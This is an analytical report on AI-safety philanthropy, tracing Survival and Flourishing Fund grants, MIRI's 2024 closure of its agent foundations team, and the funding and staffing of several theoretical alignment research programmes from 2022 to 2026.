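The table sorts the grants by each group's main work at the time. It uses the amounts the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its two lists for 2022, *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), its list for late 2023, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The late 2023 figures include Habryka's Lightspeed Grants, because Tallinn was its largest donor.

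A group that does two kinds of work counts half toward each. The main cases are the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research, which combine technical and policy work, and the Alignment Research Center in 2022, which had theorists and a team testing models. Model testing and technical training programmes count as technical. Governance includes efforts to inform the public about AI, and policy groups that cover several catastrophic risks. "Other" covers biosecurity, forecasting, community-building, funds that make their own grants, and groups whose work is unclear.

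| Round | Total | Technical | Theory | Governance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, both rounds | $18.1m | $3.8m (21%) | $2.9m (16%) | $2.6m (15%) | $8.8m (48%) |
| Early 2023 | $20.5m | $9.1m (44%) | $2.1m (10%) | $2.3m (11%) | $7.0m (34%) |
| Late 2023 | $18.8m | $5.9m (31%) | $1.8m (10%) | $6.0m (32%) | $5.2m (27%) |
| 2024 | $19.0m | $3.4m (18%) | $0.7m (4%) | $10.3m (54%) | $4.5m (24%) |
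| 2025 | $34.3m | $4.0m (12%) | $4.0m (12%) | $18.3m (53%) | $8.0m (23%) |

Governance's share of funding nearly tripled between the two rounds of 2023, just when Tallinn issued his new statement. Part of the jump came from the Future of Life Institute, whose $1.5 million in the second round all went to governance groups. Without that money, governance would still have received about 26%.

Technical grants fell in dollars as well as in share. They totaled $15.0 million over the whole of 2023 and $3.4 million in 2024, slightly less than in 2022. If technical groups had kept their 2023 share, they would have received about $7.2 million in 2024, so the fall in the fund's total grants explains roughly $7.7 million of the loss and the change in shares the other $3.8 million. That $3.8 million is the best evidence so far of displacement at a single funder. It doesn't depend much on how mixed groups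 are counted, since counting the Center for AI Safety and Palisade wholly as technical would raise the 2024 technical total only to $4.3 million.

The fund also makes grants outside these rounds. The critic who questioned Tallinn in 2025 put the fund's 2024 grants at $41 million, while the main and hardware rounds together come to about $24 million. According to Longterm Wiki, an online grants database, the grants made outside the rounds included $1 million for the Center for AI Safety (*Grant to Center for AI Safety*) and $4 million for a group called Safe AI for Humanity. If the second grant paid for technical research, it alone would more than double the technical total for the year. Tallinn has also said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the fund's site.

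### The technical groups that received less

The largest technical grantees of 2022 and 2023 lost most of their money from the fund.

| Group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, now METR (tests models for dangerous abilities) | Part of the grant below | $3,247,000 | $204,000 | $548,000 |
| Alignment Research Center, apart from ARC Evals after 2022 | $2,179,000 | None | $197,000 | None |
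| FAR AI (technical research and events) | $524,000 | $3,968,000 | $383,000 | $919,000 |
| Redwood Research | $1,274,000 | $1,098,000 | None | None |
| Apollo Research | None | $883,000 | $251,000 | None |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, through a partner charity | $168,000 | $631,000 | None | None |

METR and FAR AI account for more than half of the fall in technical grants between 2023 and 2024. A single $3.2 million grant in early 2023 made that year look unusually good, and there was no reason to expect the fund to repeat it every year. MATS's funding fell later, from $639,000 in 2024 to $289,000 in 2025.

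A group's absence from the list of grantees doesn't show that the fund rejected it. The group may not have applied, or the recommenders may have thought it could raise the money elsewhere. In the S-process, a dollar is worth less to a group that another donor will fund anyway. Open Philanthropy had supported Redwood and FAR AI, so a recommender who thought highly of both could still have scored them low.

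The remaining money also came with more conditions. In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money from other donors. Matching was optional, but the algorithm favored groups that chose it. More than half of that year's $4.0 million for technical work was pledged as matching funds, compared with about a quarter of the governance money. FAR AI chose a rate of 25 cents for every outside dollar, so it needed nearly $2.9 million from others to claim its full $719,000 pledge.

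### The 2024 round

In its 2024 call, the fund expected to give between $5 million and $15 million. Twelve recommenders recommended $19.01 million, and the fund expected to pay $19.86 million because some groups had already received advances larger than their final grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) introduced two new tracks alongside the main one. The Freedom Track was for work that protects liberties and self-government from concentrated power, and the Fairness Track was for work that spreads AI's benefits and counters monopoly and discrimination. Each new track had three recommenders, who could also fund applicants from outside it. The fund wanted to support values that people now associate with the political right or left, and that a bipartisan panel might neglect. All three tracks could consider alignment research,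 but the new ones gave governance groups two more panels with a particular interest in their subject.

Applicants also had to win a Speculation Grant, an advance from one of the fund's approved grantors before the main decision. Recommenders did not have to look at applications without one, so a theorist needed to interest a grantor first and then a recommender.

The fund's deadline was 1 July, soon after Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. Some of the groups affected relied on the round that followed. Lightcone Infrastructure received $513,500, the Foundation for American Innovation $518,000, and MIRI $54,000. The three grants made up about 6% of the round.

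Benjamin Todd, one of the six Main Track recommenders, estimated that groups closed off from Good Ventures faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. If an ordinary group could get funding for a project that scored 4 per dollar, a closed-off group would have needed a score between 6 and 12. The estimate covered policy groups as well as MIRI and Lightcone, so it is a better measure of the effect of losing one very large donor than of any preference for governance over research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) listed more grants that the recommenders would have made with a larger budget, in the hope that other donors would pay for them.

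### Theory fell in 2024 and recovered in 2025

Funding for theory followed a different path from funding for experimental work. In late 2023, about $1.6 million of the $1.8 million for theory came through Lightspeed Grants. That included $493,000 for Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's formal alignment group, and $100,400 for one person's research on agent foundations. The fund's own recommenders gave theory only about $220,000, or 2% of their total. The 2024 list had no Lightspeed grants, and theory's total fell to $712,000.

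The loss of Lightspeed, perhaps along with the requirement to get a Speculation Grant, seems to explain this drop better than Good Ventures does. Good Ventures might explain Redwood's drop, but it can't explain this one in the same way. Todd considered most agent foundations work to be below Open Philanthropy's bar, so the fund's recommenders had no reason to assume that a richer donor would step in.

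In 2025, theory received about $4.0 million, more than in any earlier year. The largest grants were $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers from other disciplines, and $706,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. The Eisenstat Research Program, led by a former MIRI researcher, received $593,000, John Wentworth received $258,000, and Vanessa Kosoy's new laboratory received $140,000. About $1.4 million of the theory money was in matching pledges, including almost all of PIBBSS's grant, so theorists could be sure of only about $2.6 million.

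Freedom Track recommenders supplied about 70% of the money for theory in 2025 and about two-thirds in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Nell Watson, an AI ethicist, served on the track both years, with a third recommender who chose to stay anonymous. The fund doesn't publish individual scores, so outsiders can't tell which of them favoured theory. Because so few people direct so much of the money, a change of recommenders could sharply cut funding for theory.

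Theory gained money at the fund despite Tallinn's interest in governance, partly because the total grew by $15 million in a year. Governance received more than half of the increase and theory about a fifth. Technical groups gained only $0.6 million.

The fund's main round for 2026 came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its planned range of $14 million to $28 million. If the fund divided this money as it did in 2025, technical groups and theoretical groups would each receive $7 million to $8 million as a category, and governance would receive about $34 million. Theorists would receive far more than in any earlier year, but technical groups would receive about half of what they did in 2023.

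## MIRI closes its agent foundations team

In 2022 most agent foundations research took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders, including the two who had set up the agent foundations team, closed it in 2024, within months of putting policy work ahead of research. At first sight, the closure looks like a case of governance work displacing theory.

### From 2013 to 2024

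MIRI had changed its plans several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013.

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, most of it secret, which became its largest focus. MIRI wanted to find a way of building AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. In December 2020, executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution,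 the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself, but he thought progress had been too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

Soares was not writing about agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory in that field as its most interesting public work of the year. But Soares also wrote that MIRI's research leaders were pessimistic about most proposals in the wider field.

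MIRI began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, but kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. The forum user Roko counted 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022.

In 2023 MIRI's leaders found their new plan. That spring Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Stewart (2024) reported in *April 2024 Newsletter* that his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. In December Malo Bourgon, who had recently replaced Soares as MIRI's chief executive, was a guest at a forum on AI risk. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely a doomsday was.

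MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024. Its first aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It expected to continue research but to give priority to policy and communications. By April it was hiring communications staff and had started a technical AI governance team. The team had two members, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, began with its plan to persuade policymakers and the public that frontier AI development should stop. MIRI then announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, later wrote that the discussions that led to this decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI's leaders were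 therefore probably debating the team's future soon after they announced the new strategy.

### Two problems the team worked on

The first problem is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. The usual mathematical model of a decision-maker separates the agent from its environment, with information coming in and actions going out through a fixed channel. A chess program fits this model because nothing on the board can alter the program. A powerful AI system would not, because its code would run on computers inside the world it was trying to predict, and it might be able to change those computers or copy itself.

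The division between agent and environment also depends on who is drawing it. For example, a delivery robot might run two programs, one that chooses a fast or slow route and one that decides whether to recharge first. An observer can treat the route program as an agent with two options and the charging program as part of its environment. The same physical facts also allow the observer to treat the whole robot as an agent with four options.

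Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames describes each way of drawing the line between agent and environment as a table. The rows are the things the agent could do, the columns are the ways the environment could be, and each cell holds the resulting outcome. Comparing tables can show, for example, when one agent is part of another, as the route program is part of the robot. Garrabrant hoped the theory would also help with the order of events, which becomes confusing when an agent's decision depends on a prediction or a proof about that decision.

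An agent is also smaller than the world it is in, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world, and every hypothesis it considers may be wrong. Standard probability theory works best when one of the hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the other theory that MIRI singled out in 2020, for agents that cannot assume that any of their hypotheses is true.

The second problem is determining when one intelligence can trust another. Demski calls his work on it the "Tiling Agents" program. Suppose an AI system is considering replacing itself with a more capable version. It can't predict everything the new version would do, because a system that could would already be as capable. It has to decide on general grounds, such as what it knows about the new version's goals.

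Suppose an AI accepts a replacement only if it can prove that the replacement will act well, and the replacement acts on whatever it can prove using the same rules. The AI then needs to prove that anything those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself in general, so the AI would have to refuse even a perfectly safe replacement. Researchers therefore look for weaker conditions that would still justify trust.

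A reader asked Demski whether tiling just meant accurate copying. He replied that only certain properties have to survive, such as those that matter for safety, and that a successor could differ in every other way. The results could also apply to people, who will have to decide when to trust AI systems they can't predict in detail.

### The leaders' reasons

The main reason MIRI gave in the newsletter was that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. Agent foundations research had already been under way for about ten years. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, was nine years away.

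Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone alive could solve alignment. They wanted to make people smarter first, perhaps by simulating human brains on computers, and leave the work to those smarter people.

The leaders considered two alternatives to closing the team. One was to give it a different focus, which MIRI did not describe. But a staff member who disagreed with the January strategy had suggested that MIRI draw on its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use in safety standards. This person thought research was still MIRI's greatest strength over the longer term.

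The other option was to make the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives donations on a group's behalf and handles its administration. Like AI Impacts, a research group that MIRI already sponsored, the team would have spent only money given for its own work. MIRI wrote only that parting ways "made the most sense".

One LessWrong commenter was surprised that MIRI had rejected sponsorship. The commenter argued that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, so an organisation that wants a pause should want research on the problems the pause is meant to leave time for. The commenter also anticipated the leaders' plan to wait for smarter people, and said those people would need as much earlier work as possible to build on. Another commenter argued that the value of a delay depends on its length multiplied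 by the rate of progress, so delaying powerful AI by a year would achieve little if nobody did useful alignment research during that year.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and expected to support more. It was open to projects that would be valuable with or without a pause. Its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, although he thought the field was better off with the work.

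This justifies ending the salaries better than it justifies refusing sponsorship. A charity with limited money has to choose what to fund, and MIRI's leaders had made that choice. But a sponsored group would have relied on its own donations, so MIRI would mainly have had to provide administration and accept responsibility for the group's conduct. That seems a small burden if the work was worthwhile.

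Some people who valued the research still preferred a separation. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that agent foundations should be ready for a time when AI could help with it, but after talking to the team decided not to publish it. This person concluded that the researchers would be better off at an institution that believed in their work, where they could choose their own agendas and control their own budget. Another commenter thought donors who disliked MIRI's politics would find it easier to fund the researchers separately.

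### Whether MIRI could have afforded the team

When it wrote off the 2017 research, MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as good and held no winter fundraiser. It had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. The following year it received the two cryptocurrency gifts, together worth about $20 million, enough for about three years of spending. MIRI ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025.

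From 2019 to 2023, MIRI's yearly expenses ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. The table shows its finances around the time of the closure. The 2022 figure is Roko's estimate of total assets, and the later ones are MIRI's projections of its reserves.

| Year | Spending | Money at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.4 million | About $20 million |
| 2024 | $5.6 million | $16 million |
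| 2025 | $7.1 million | $10 million |

MIRI planned a fundraiser for 2024 but cancelled it because it had just over two years of reserves, its usual target. Earlier in the year it had expected to fall below that target by December, but lower spending and good investment returns prevented this. Its leaders may therefore have been a little more worried about money in June than the final figures suggest.

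MIRI could still have afforded the team. If it had five researchers who each cost $200,000 a year (both numbers are guesses), keeping them would have cost $500,000 in the second half of 2024 and $1 million in 2025. MIRI's reserves would have fallen from about 2.4 years of its planned 2025 spending to 2.0, which still met its target.

MIRI needed money by the end of 2025, when it asked donors for $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its reserves had fallen, and it planned to spend about $8 million in 2026. Most of the growth in spending was in the work that had replaced alignment research. MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, and most of the research money was for governance. The shortage came more than a year after the team closed, so it can't have caused the closure.

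### Where the researchers went

In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for just over a month. He had applied for grants and looked for jobs but had not yet secured any money. Colleagues inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same research, and he planned to do so. He opened a Patreon account, through which members of the public could give him money monthly, but didn't expect it to become his main income.

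Readers were generous, but Demski's highest tier was at first $50 a month, and a commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. Another suggested adding a tier of $10,000 a month, which over a year would pay for a researcher. To raise that $120,000 a year, Demski would have needed 200 people at $50 a month or 20 at $500. Someone signed up for $500 a month soon after he added that tier. Such appeals can help a well-known researcher through a few bad months, but few theorists have 20 supporters who can each give $6,000 a year.

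Demski also wrote that years of secret work at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He had never been clear what would happen if the researchers found something good enough, and he thought secrecy had slowed them down because they got less criticism. The secrecy probably made fundraising harder too, since MIRI had kept most of its research private and theorists can't easily persuade new donors with results they aren't allowed to show them. Demski said he intended to publish more.

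The team members were looking for new funders in the same summer that Good Ventures withdrew from some of the causes around MIRI. In that year's main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000, all from the Freedom Track, for Eisenstat Research Directions, the project of another MIRI researcher. MIRI was listed as one of two charities that would receive the money. The fund calculated that the project would have received another $70,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $130,000 if it had been $10 million larger. No grant in the round was in Demski's or Garrabrant's name.

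By 2025 Eisenstat's programme was much better funded, with a recommendation of $593,000. He has probably done best of the three financially, though he had to wait a year for the funding.

The former colleagues did not immediately form a new group. The person who wrote the unpublished letter had spent weeks trying to find them a fiscal sponsor, but reported in mid-2024 that the researchers had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. The most likely short-term result was an umbrella organisation for people working separately. One reply welcomed this, arguing that a shared agenda should emerge from exploration rather than be imposed.

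The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) has since become the closest thing the field has to a shared organization. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants for it, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for designing algorithms. Together they equaled about 3% of MIRI's spending that year. AFFINE is not a continuation of MIRI's old team. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, an appeal for money to prepare its next event, lists Mateusz Bagiński as its creator.

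In 2026 AFFINE held its first seminar, a month-long retreat for thirty people, most of them with a scientific or technical background. Demski was one of the 19 mentors, but Garrabrant and Eisenstat were not. Participants taught one another, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic, and the organisers told them not to expect significant progress within the month. The organisers believe that funders reward quick results that are easy to understand, and that this pushes newcomers away from the hardest questions and towards problems that other sciences already know how to describe.

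Their other argument concerns AI's growing role in research. They expect AI systems to become very good at problems with clear statements and checkable answers, which would leave people to find the right questions. Demski told them that a recent version of Anthropic's Claude let him "just keep going and keep making progress" in a way that felt new. If AI speeds up theory, Soares and Yudkowsky may have been too quick to assume that the work would take too long, though the same AI progress also leaves less time to finish it.

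A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They had chosen to spend a month there, and the score doesn't measure whether any of them will produce good theory. AFFINE's organisers put little weight on the numbers. They plan a second seminar in January 2027 and a longer fellowship, and hope eventually to run a hub that supports several research organisations. So far AFFINE offers a way into agent foundations, but it has not replaced the salaries MIRI paid.

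Demski was still doing research in 2026, and Eisenstat had his own funded programme. MIRI had described Garrabrant as continuing independently. None of the three is known to have left theory for governance work.

### Whether governance displaced the team

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in alignment research before interest in AI policy surged. They cut back that research from late 2020, more than two years before the surge, and had been pessimistic about most other people's alignment work for at least as long. In 2024 they had enough money to pay for both the theorists and the new teams, so funding governance work did not require cutting the theorists.

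The new policy work helps to explain the timing. MIRI had kept the agent foundations team for more than three years after it began cutting back, despite its leaders' doubts. According to the January 2024 strategy, they changed course because they had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public had responded to their warnings better than they expected. They still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than anything else. Without that public response, they might have let a small team carry on, since they had money and would have had nothing better to spend it on.

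MIRI's attention shifted more clearly than its money did. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team inside MIRI, but from 2023 they spent much of their time on interviews, articles and a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some research staff moved as well. Peter Barnett, who had co-written a MIRI report arguing that training powerful AI would end in catastrophe by default, became one of the first two members of the technical governance team.

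One critic of the new strategy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. Nobody has measured that effect. Some participants at AFFINE's seminar worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory programme, but they now plan to invite such people because those who came said they had learned more there than at events designed for governance.

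## Theoretical alignment research outside MIRI

MIRI's agent foundations team was the best-known group of alignment theorists, but other theory programmes were active in the same years. All of them worked amid growing interest in AI governance, so that interest alone can't explain why some expanded and others stayed at two or three people.

The main record of how many people work on theoretical alignment outside MIRI is a yearly survey of research agendas. It first appeared in 2023, followed by *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. For most agendas, the reviewers name some researchers and funders and estimate the staff in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

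### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth suspects that the world makes certain concepts useful to any observer, so an AI system would learn roughly the same concept of a tree as people do. He and David Lorell have tried to make this precise. Suppose someone rolls a biased die 2,000 times and gives Alice the first 1,000 results and Bob the rest. Each can work out the bias from their half, and once they know the bias, neither half helps to predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a natural latent. They argue that, under certain conditions, observers who make the same predictions can translate such quantities into each other's terms. If this holds for the concepts that matter, researchers might find the part of an AI system that sets its goals and make it refer to human values instead.

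In 2023 the reviewers guessed that two people worked on this, and in 2024 and 2025 they gave a range of one to ten. The only funder they named in 2024 was EA Funds, LTFF's parent, which fits Wentworth's stipend from LTFF, and they named no funders in 2025.

Some former MIRI theorists have contributed to this area. Arb Research's list of ten outputs for 2025 includes a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat and a paper by Scott Garrabrant and others on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another.

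### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power that can be used to prove that a given training method produces an aligned agent. One of her main tools is regret, the gap between the reward a learner gets and what it would have got if it had known its environment from the start. A regret bound is a proof that this gap stays small. Most existing bounds assume that no mistake is permanent and that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, and neither assumption is safe for a powerful AI system acting in the real world. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism removes the need for a true hypothesis.

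The survey lists two staff in 2023 and three in each later year. The funders in 2023 were MIRI, MATS, Lightspeed Grants and the charity Effective Ventures. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a page for prospective trainees, describes Kosoy as a research associate at MIRI. By 2025 the funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies. One of those bodies, ARIA, was already supporting her in 2024, though for work on AI systems that come with proofs of safety.

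New money for staff was harder to find. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher in her group, but raised nothing. The *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* also collects donations for researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda through fiscal sponsorship, which MIRI decided against for its own team.

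### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center wants to predict how a neural network will behave by analysing its structure instead of only testing it. A full proof about a network with billions of parameters is probably out of reach, so the center studies heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that researchers can revise when they notice something left out.

Suppose a network does something disastrous only when two internal conditions occur together, and each occurs once in 100,000 inputs. If the conditions are independent, the estimate is one disaster in 10 billion inputs. If researchers find that the same feature of the input triggers both, the estimate rises to one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 inputs would probably find no disaster in either case, although disasters are 100,000 times more likely in the second. By 2025 the center's immediate goal was a method whose predictions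 are provably at least as accurate as those from running the network on a sample of inputs.

In 2023 the reviewers had no staff estimate, funder or public output for this work. A year later they estimated that one to ten people worked on it, named six of them, and put public funding for 2023 and 2024 at $1.7 million, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for those years show only $197,000 for the center's theorists. If the $1.7 million total is right, most of it came from the Future of Life Institute, a governance organisation.

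The programme's founder, Paul Christiano, left for government. He was the first researcher named under this agenda in 2023, and the 2024 edition lists him under the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested AI models. Dávid Matolcsi, one of the six researchers named in 2024, is not on the 2025 list, which cites his critique of the research plan. The work had also begun to interest academics, including Scott Aaronson, a prominent computer scientist who co-wrote a 2025 paper on one of the center's conjectures.

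### Singular learning theory at Timaeus

Many different settings of a neural network's parameters can make it behave in exactly the same way. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how this affects learning. It considers the region of settings near a trained network whose error is within a small amount ε of the network's own. If the region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ as ε shrinks, the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. Halving ε halves the volume when λ is 1 and shrinks it about a thousandfold when λ is 10. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work about equally well, which is one sense in which the network has found a simple solution. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2, but a neural network's is usually much lower.

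Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, measures the coefficient while a network trains. Changes in the coefficient can mark stages of development, and the researchers then look for what the network learned in each stage. They hope to catch dangerous abilities or goals as they form. Two of them, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, also work on tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

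The 2023 edition listed Timaeus with ten staff and $145,000 in funding, which came through Manifund. In 2024 the staff estimate was "10+?" and public funding for 2023 and 2024 was $700,050. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds had become donors. By 2025 the reviewers had put Timaeus into a wider area of 10 to 50 people who study how networks change during training.

### Computational mechanics at Simplex

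Computational mechanics, which began in physics, studies what a system must keep track of to predict what comes next. For example, a machine might switch between three hidden states and print a symbol each time. Someone who sees only the symbols can never be sure of the state, but can keep a probability for each. The three probabilities add up to one, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The theory specifies exactly which points a perfect predictor would pass through, and for some machines they form a fractal.

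Paul Riechers, Adam Shai and their colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, solely to guess the next symbol from such a machine. They still found the predicted fractal in the network's internal activity. Riechers and Shai lead Simplex, a research organisation that aims to extend the method to the most capable models.

In 2024 the reviewers estimated that Simplex had one to ten staff and $74,000 of public funding, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 they placed it in a wider research area, the structure and geometry of what networks represent. That area had 10 to 50 people, and academic groups, Coefficient Giving and the Astera Institute, a science nonprofit, funded it. Riechers was an author of at least three of the 13 outputs listed for the area.

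### How far to trust the estimates

The table brings the survey's figures together.

| Programme | Staff, 2023 | Staff, 2024 | Staff, 2025 | Public funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 | None given |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 | $123,000 |
| Heuristic arguments | No estimate | 1–10 | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
| Singular learning theory at Timaeus | 10 | 10+? | 10–50, wider area | $700,050 |
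| Computational mechanics at Simplex | No entry | 1–10 | 10–50, wider area | $74,000 |

The reviewers say they rely mainly on public information and are not specialists in most of the agendas. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. The 2023 edition was unpaid work, according to Manifund's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, the fundraising page for the next edition. The reviewers talked to a couple of dozen researchers to check their 2023 summaries, but still warned that the edition probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. According to the reviewers' *Methodology*, ten colleagues read the full 2025 draft, and 50 researchers were then asked for a quick look at their own subjects. None of the editions gives a formula for the staff numbers, which seem to be informed guesses.

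Those guesses are coarse. Alex Altair, who leads a small theory group, pointed out in a comment on the 2024 edition that his "1–10" should be 2. A programme that grew from two people to nine would still be listed as "1–10". Some researchers, including Murfet and Hoogland, appear under several agendas, so adding up the agendas would count them more than once.

Changes between years are even less reliable. The reviewers estimated that over 1,000 people in 2024 and over 500 in 2025 were improving models by adjusting their outputs, the everyday alignment work of AI companies. Half of them are very unlikely to have left in a year when the reviewers thought the whole field was growing by about 20%. The reviewers also reorganised their categories, so Timaeus and Simplex have no separate staff figures for 2025.

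The funding figures are far from complete. Public funding of $123,000 over two years would give Kosoy's two or three people roughly $25,000 each a year, but LTFF and MIRI had earlier agreed to pay about $100,000 a year for Kosoy alone. The 2025 edition lists no funder for natural abstractions, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth that year. The reviewers stopped collecting funding totals in 2025.

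At least one entry in the 2025 edition had worse problems. A commenter whose organisation it described said that the links to its three outputs worked, but that the titles seemed to be invented and the critique listed with them did not exist. The commenter suspected a language model was responsible. The reviewers replied that they had written the review themselves and used language models only for specific tasks, such as sorting links. The five theory entries name real researchers and mostly well-known papers, so they are probably not much affected. The survey is good enough to distinguish a programme of three people from one of ten or more, but not to track small changes from year to year.

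### Why some theory found money

Timaeus and Simplex both make testable predictions about trained networks, and both attracted more donors over time. Such predictions also make research easier for funders to assess. When Oliver Habryka evaluated Kosoy for LTFF, he could find nobody to explain her agenda to him fairly simply. A funder who can't follow the geometry behind the learning coefficient can still see whether the coefficient changes when a network learns a new skill. Many more people can judge such a result than a proof about idealised agents.

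Simplex is the better example because it published the fractal result in 2024, while its known funding was still tiny. A year later, larger funders were supporting its area. Timaeus raised its first $145,000 before it had published much, mostly on a promise to study real networks.

Kosoy has made no comparable predictions, partly by choice. In a note to the 2024 edition, she wrote that she did not expect plain foundation models, such as language models trained only to predict text, to transform the world. Her group had four funders by 2025 but has stayed at about three people. It evidently did not need testable predictions to survive, though it may have needed them to grow.

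The Alignment Research Center fits the pattern less well. It received the most public money of the five in 2023 and 2024, although in 2023 the reviewers had found nothing public from it on heuristic arguments. Donors probably gave partly because of Christiano's reputation, since he had led alignment research at OpenAI and the center's Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest was well known. The reviewers listed five pieces of work for 2024, including work closer to real networks on estimating the probability of rare outputs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nothing for the center in 2025. Open Philanthropy made rare outputs a favourite topic in its open call that year, so the center may have had money that the survey missed.

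The theory programme that did worst, Tamsin Leake's Orthogonal, had neither a famous leader nor testable predictions. It tried to write down a goal in pure mathematics that would be safe for an AI system of unlimited power to pursue. The 2023 edition listed about three people and at least $438,000 for it, the 2024 edition listed $55,000, and the 2025 edition has no section for the idea. The two sums add up to the $493,000 that Orthogonal received through Lightspeed Grants in late 2023, so the reviewers may have split one set of grants between two years. If so, the drop is not real, and they found no new money in 2024.

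Five programmes and one failure are too few to separate the effect of predictions from that of a founder's reputation or of who assessed the grants. Programmes that run experiments also have more use for extra staff. An engineer can start measuring learning coefficients within weeks, but Kosoy needs mathematicians willing to spend a long time learning her methods. Her unsuccessful appeal for a third researcher shows that she could still have used more money.

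### The argument over tractable problems

At the end of 2024, Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field as a whole prefers work that is easy to make progress on. It opens with the joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, although he lost them in the park. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared problems and methods and then progress much faster, but he now considered that hope basically dead. He argued that researchers had begun to agree on methods, but mostly on methods for easy problems, because ideas that produce quick results attract the most followers.

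He thought this happened without anyone intending it. In his account, newcomers try the central problems, such as how to align a system much more intelligent than its makers, and make no progress for months. They then find a related problem they can make progress on, and come to believe that it matters. They publish, train students and judge other people's work, so the next group of newcomers starts with the easier problem. This explanation doesn't require anyone to prefer governance or any funder to cut a grant.

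Wentworth has a stake in the argument because his own work is among the neglected kind. He also assumes that he can tell which problems are hard, but his critics dispute that he can.

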